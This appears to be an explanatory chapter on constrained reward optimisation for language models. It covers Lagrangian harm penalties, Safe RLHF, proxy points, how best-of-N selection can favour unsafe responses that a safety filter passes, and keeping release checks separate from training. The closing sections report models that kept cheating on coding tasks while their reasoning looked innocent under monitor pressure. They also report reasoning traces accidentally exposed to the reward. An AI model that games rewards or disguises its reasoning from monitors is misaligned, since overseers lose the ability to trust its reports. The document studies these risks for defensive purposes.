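| 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.65 | −0.2 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 1.55 | −0.1 | 1.50 |

The penalty weight, λ, grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks once the policy is within it, which leaves more room to earn reward. Developers set the limit on harm and training finds the weight, whereas with an exchange rate they choose the weight and find out later how much harm results. If λ settles at 1.5, raising the limit by 0.1 would increase the quantity that training maximises by about 0.15.

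#### Safe RLHF and proxy points

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), brought the method to language models. Raters ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the harm model learned from both these labels and the harmlessness rankings. Unlike the scores of a model trained only on comparisons, its scores therefore had a meaningful zero, with unsafe responses above it and safe ones below.

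Dai, Pan and colleagues wanted every response to have a harm score below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, according to human labels. Human raters also judged the final model more helpful than the original. The limit may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers added prompts from new attacks on the model in the later rounds. They also scored the results with reward and harm models trained on data from all three rounds, but those scores are weaker evidence than the human labels because the scoring models and the policy learned partly from the same data.

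The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. But in an idealised version of the problem, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would give the same policy as the adjustable penalty. The researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5, so one in that range might have closed some of the gap. The adjustable penalty's main advantage is that developers don't have to search for the right weight by hand.

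Also in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied a limit to the learned reward itself. They experimentally found each reward model's proxy point, the reward value beyond which true quality starts to fall, and then trained the policy to stay below it. Dai, Chen and colleagues later tested this method against their gold model. The learned reward stayed near its limit as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies can earn the same average reward, so quality can change while that average stays constant. Finding the proxy points also requires an independent quality measure, which a team could use for monitoring even without the limit.

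#### Limits that hold at the end of training

λ responds to harm that has already happened, so it can overshoot and leave the policy swinging between too cautious and too harmful. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the usual theory covers only the average of all the policies during training, whereas developers release the last one. They give an example with just two possible responses, where the limit allows the riskier response at most 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary updates oscillate and never settle on a policy.

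Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is to update λ using a prediction of the next excess of harm, calculated as twice the latest excess minus the previous one. If the excess has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, λ changes as though the excess were already 0.2. They proved that the last policy then converges, and tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately large training steps. The new method met the safety limit, and the ordinary one ended with worse safety scores. But they scored the results with the same reward and harm models that had guided the training, so the experiment supports their claim about stability but doesn't show that people would find the responses less harmful.

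*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) finds λ without training the policy. The method samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts. In the paper's idealised policy, average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. Best-of-n selection then picks the response with the highest reward minus λ times harm.

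For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a λ of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. With this λ, best-of-n had the best balance among the methods that leave the policy unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better.

Those comparisons used specialised models to score responses to 1,024 prompts. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was not separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the specialised models learned from human labels collected under the same scheme as those used to train the reward and harm models, so they may share some of those models' mistakes. Human ratings of the three sets of responses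 would help settle the question.

### When selection concentrates a filter's mistakes

Many products use a safety model as a filter. The system draws N responses, discards those that the filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that the filter will pass a few unsafe responses by mistake, and that selecting for the highest reward may then favour them.

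For any level of reward, let a be the chance that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above that level. Let b be the same chance for an unsafe response. Then

chance of returning an unsafe response ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one unsafe response scores above the level and no safe one does. When that happens, the system must return an unsafe response. Suppose 1 per cent of responses are unsafe but pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and 99 per cent with 500. Cutting that share to 0.1 per cent would only delay the problem, since the figure would reach 63 per cent again with 1,000 draws.

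This is a bad case, but safe responses often score well enough to be selected. Wachi and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used Llama Guard 3 as the filter. A separate classifier then judged which of the selected responses were unsafe. They ran the selection separately with two reward models, Skywork and Beaver, which comes from the Safe RLHF project.

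| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses returned, one draw | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe responses returned, best of 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response had passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows split the best-of-256 figures by cause, apart from rounding. Both reward models were given the same responses and the same filter decisions, so the whole difference came from how they ranked the responses that passed. One reason may be that Safe RLHF trained Beaver only on helpfulness and used a separate model for harm. Without that second model, Beaver's training would not have taught it to score a useful answer lower for being harmful.

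Llama Guard had passed all of these responses. A team that also used it to check the finished product would have measured no violations, whether the product sampled one response or 256. The classifier that revealed the difference also makes mistakes, but it was not used to select the responses.

Wachi and colleagues also limit how strongly the system may favour high scores. Let κ be the share of filtered responses that are unsafe, and C the average factor by which selection has made the returned responses more probable. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at most

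κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

however many responses the system draws. If κ is 2.5 per cent and C is 1.1, the limit is 7.4 per cent. Weaker selection can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter has already passed, and it sometimes makes things worse. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary selection, because it made less use of a reward model that happened to rank safe responses higher.

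The theory applies to independent draws. Wachi and colleagues suspect that an agent that uses the scores to guide a step-by-step search could concentrate the mistakes further, but they haven't tested this. In reinforcement learning, earlier scores also determine which responses become more likely, so the same concern applies to training against a harm model.

### Reward, limit or separate check?

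Developers can put a metric in the reward, set a limit on it during training, or keep it out of training and use it only as a check.

Adding a metric to the reward works for a quantity the team is willing to trade, such as a few extra tokens, but like any weighted score, it doesn't guarantee a particular level. If there is an amount of loss the team won't accept, a limit during training is better. But the limit usually applies to an average, and when the harm score comes from a model, training may lower the score without reducing the harm. A metric kept out of training is the most trustworthy check, but the policy gets no signal to avoid the loss, so the team may train one candidate after another that fails.

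How the team measures each quantity also matters. Response time is measured directly, so training on it doesn't make the measurement less accurate. But it can still cause losses elsewhere, as when a length penalty reduced accuracy on trivia questions. Safety and grounding scores depend on a judge's opinion, so a policy can improve them by producing answers that the judge rates too highly.

For those two qualities, the best arrangement is to train on them and check them, but with different data and different judges. The support assistant's team could divide the work as follows:

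| Metric | During training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Limit on the number of tokens | Seconds per response, on new requests under full load |
| Cost per successful task | Small charge for each tool call | Total spending divided by tasks that people confirm as complete |
| Supported claims | Limit, scored by one judge model | A different judge and some human review, on new documents |
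| Violation rate | Limit, scored by a harm model | A different judge and human labels, on new prompts |

The training limits need to be stricter than the release limits. If loosening a limit would raise the reward, the optimal model will lose as much as the limit allows. A candidate that loses exactly the margin nearly always fails its non-inferiority test, so a team that trained to the 1-point margin on supported claims would reject nearly every candidate. Training to a half-point loss would help, but the release test would still need a much larger sample than for a candidate with no loss.

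#### Keeping the check separate

Jarmak notes that using three judge models trained on similar data may do little against a behaviour that all three reward. The separation also has to cover who controls the check. Jarmak's system for reviewing code changes takes its rules from the existing code, so a proposed change can't weaken the rules used to judge it. Similarly, the people who train a candidate model shouldn't be able to change the prompts, the judge or the threshold while they are seeking approval for its release.

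A check can influence the candidate even if its score never enters the reward. If a team retries a task until the monitor raises no alarm, or keeps the candidate with the lowest violation rate out of twenty, it is using best-of-n selection against the check. The release decision therefore needs prompts that weren't used in that selection.

Separation can also fail by accident. Developers sometimes read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Innocent-looking reasoning from these models is weaker evidence of good behaviour because training may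 have rewarded them for producing it, though this doesn't prove that they learned to disguise their reasoning. Developers should therefore test whether the reward function can read anything they mean to reserve for checking.

#### Does this waste information?

A serious objection to keeping a check out of training is that developers knowingly produce a more harmful model if they have a judge that can detect harmful answers and don't train on its verdicts. Measuring a harm accurately doesn't help users if training could have removed it. Cursor, for example, stopped its model from making broken tool calls by counting them as failures in the reward.

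Some evidence supports the objection. Jarmak describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025), who had one model read another's reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When they used the monitor's verdicts lightly in training, both capability and alignment improved at first. Under heavier pressure, the monitored model kept cheating while its reasoning looked innocent. The study didn't find a level of pressure that would be safe for other models and tasks, so Jarmak would leave the verdicts out of the reward and give up the improvement.

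That is sensible when the monitor is the only way to detect the problem. But for most harms, developers can collect more than one set of judgements, so they can train on the known harm with some of the labels and reserve the rest for checking. This may reduce the gain from training only slightly. If a harm model follows the √log M pattern that Aouad and colleagues found, reserving 2,000 of 10,000 labels would reduce the gain by about 1 per cent.

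Splitting the labels between training and the check doesn't remove biases that all the raters share, so some of the judgements reserved for the check should come from different people or a different method. If the team has only one very good source of judgements, such as a small group of doctors, it should use most of their time for the check, unless training without their judgements produces no candidate worth testing. The check may catch a bad candidate that results from a mistake in the training signal, but a mistake in the check itself can let a harmful candidate pass.

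Developers can sometimes remove the cause of a harm without training the model against the check. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking and improving its monitoring both become harder as models advance. It has also written that it is working to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Fixing such an environment removes the reward for misbehaving, without the risk that comes with penalising what a monitor notices, which may also reward misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

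When a check finds a new harm, the team should train the model on the examples that revealed it. Those prompts are then part of the training data, so the next check needs new ones, and preferably a judge that wasn't used in that training.
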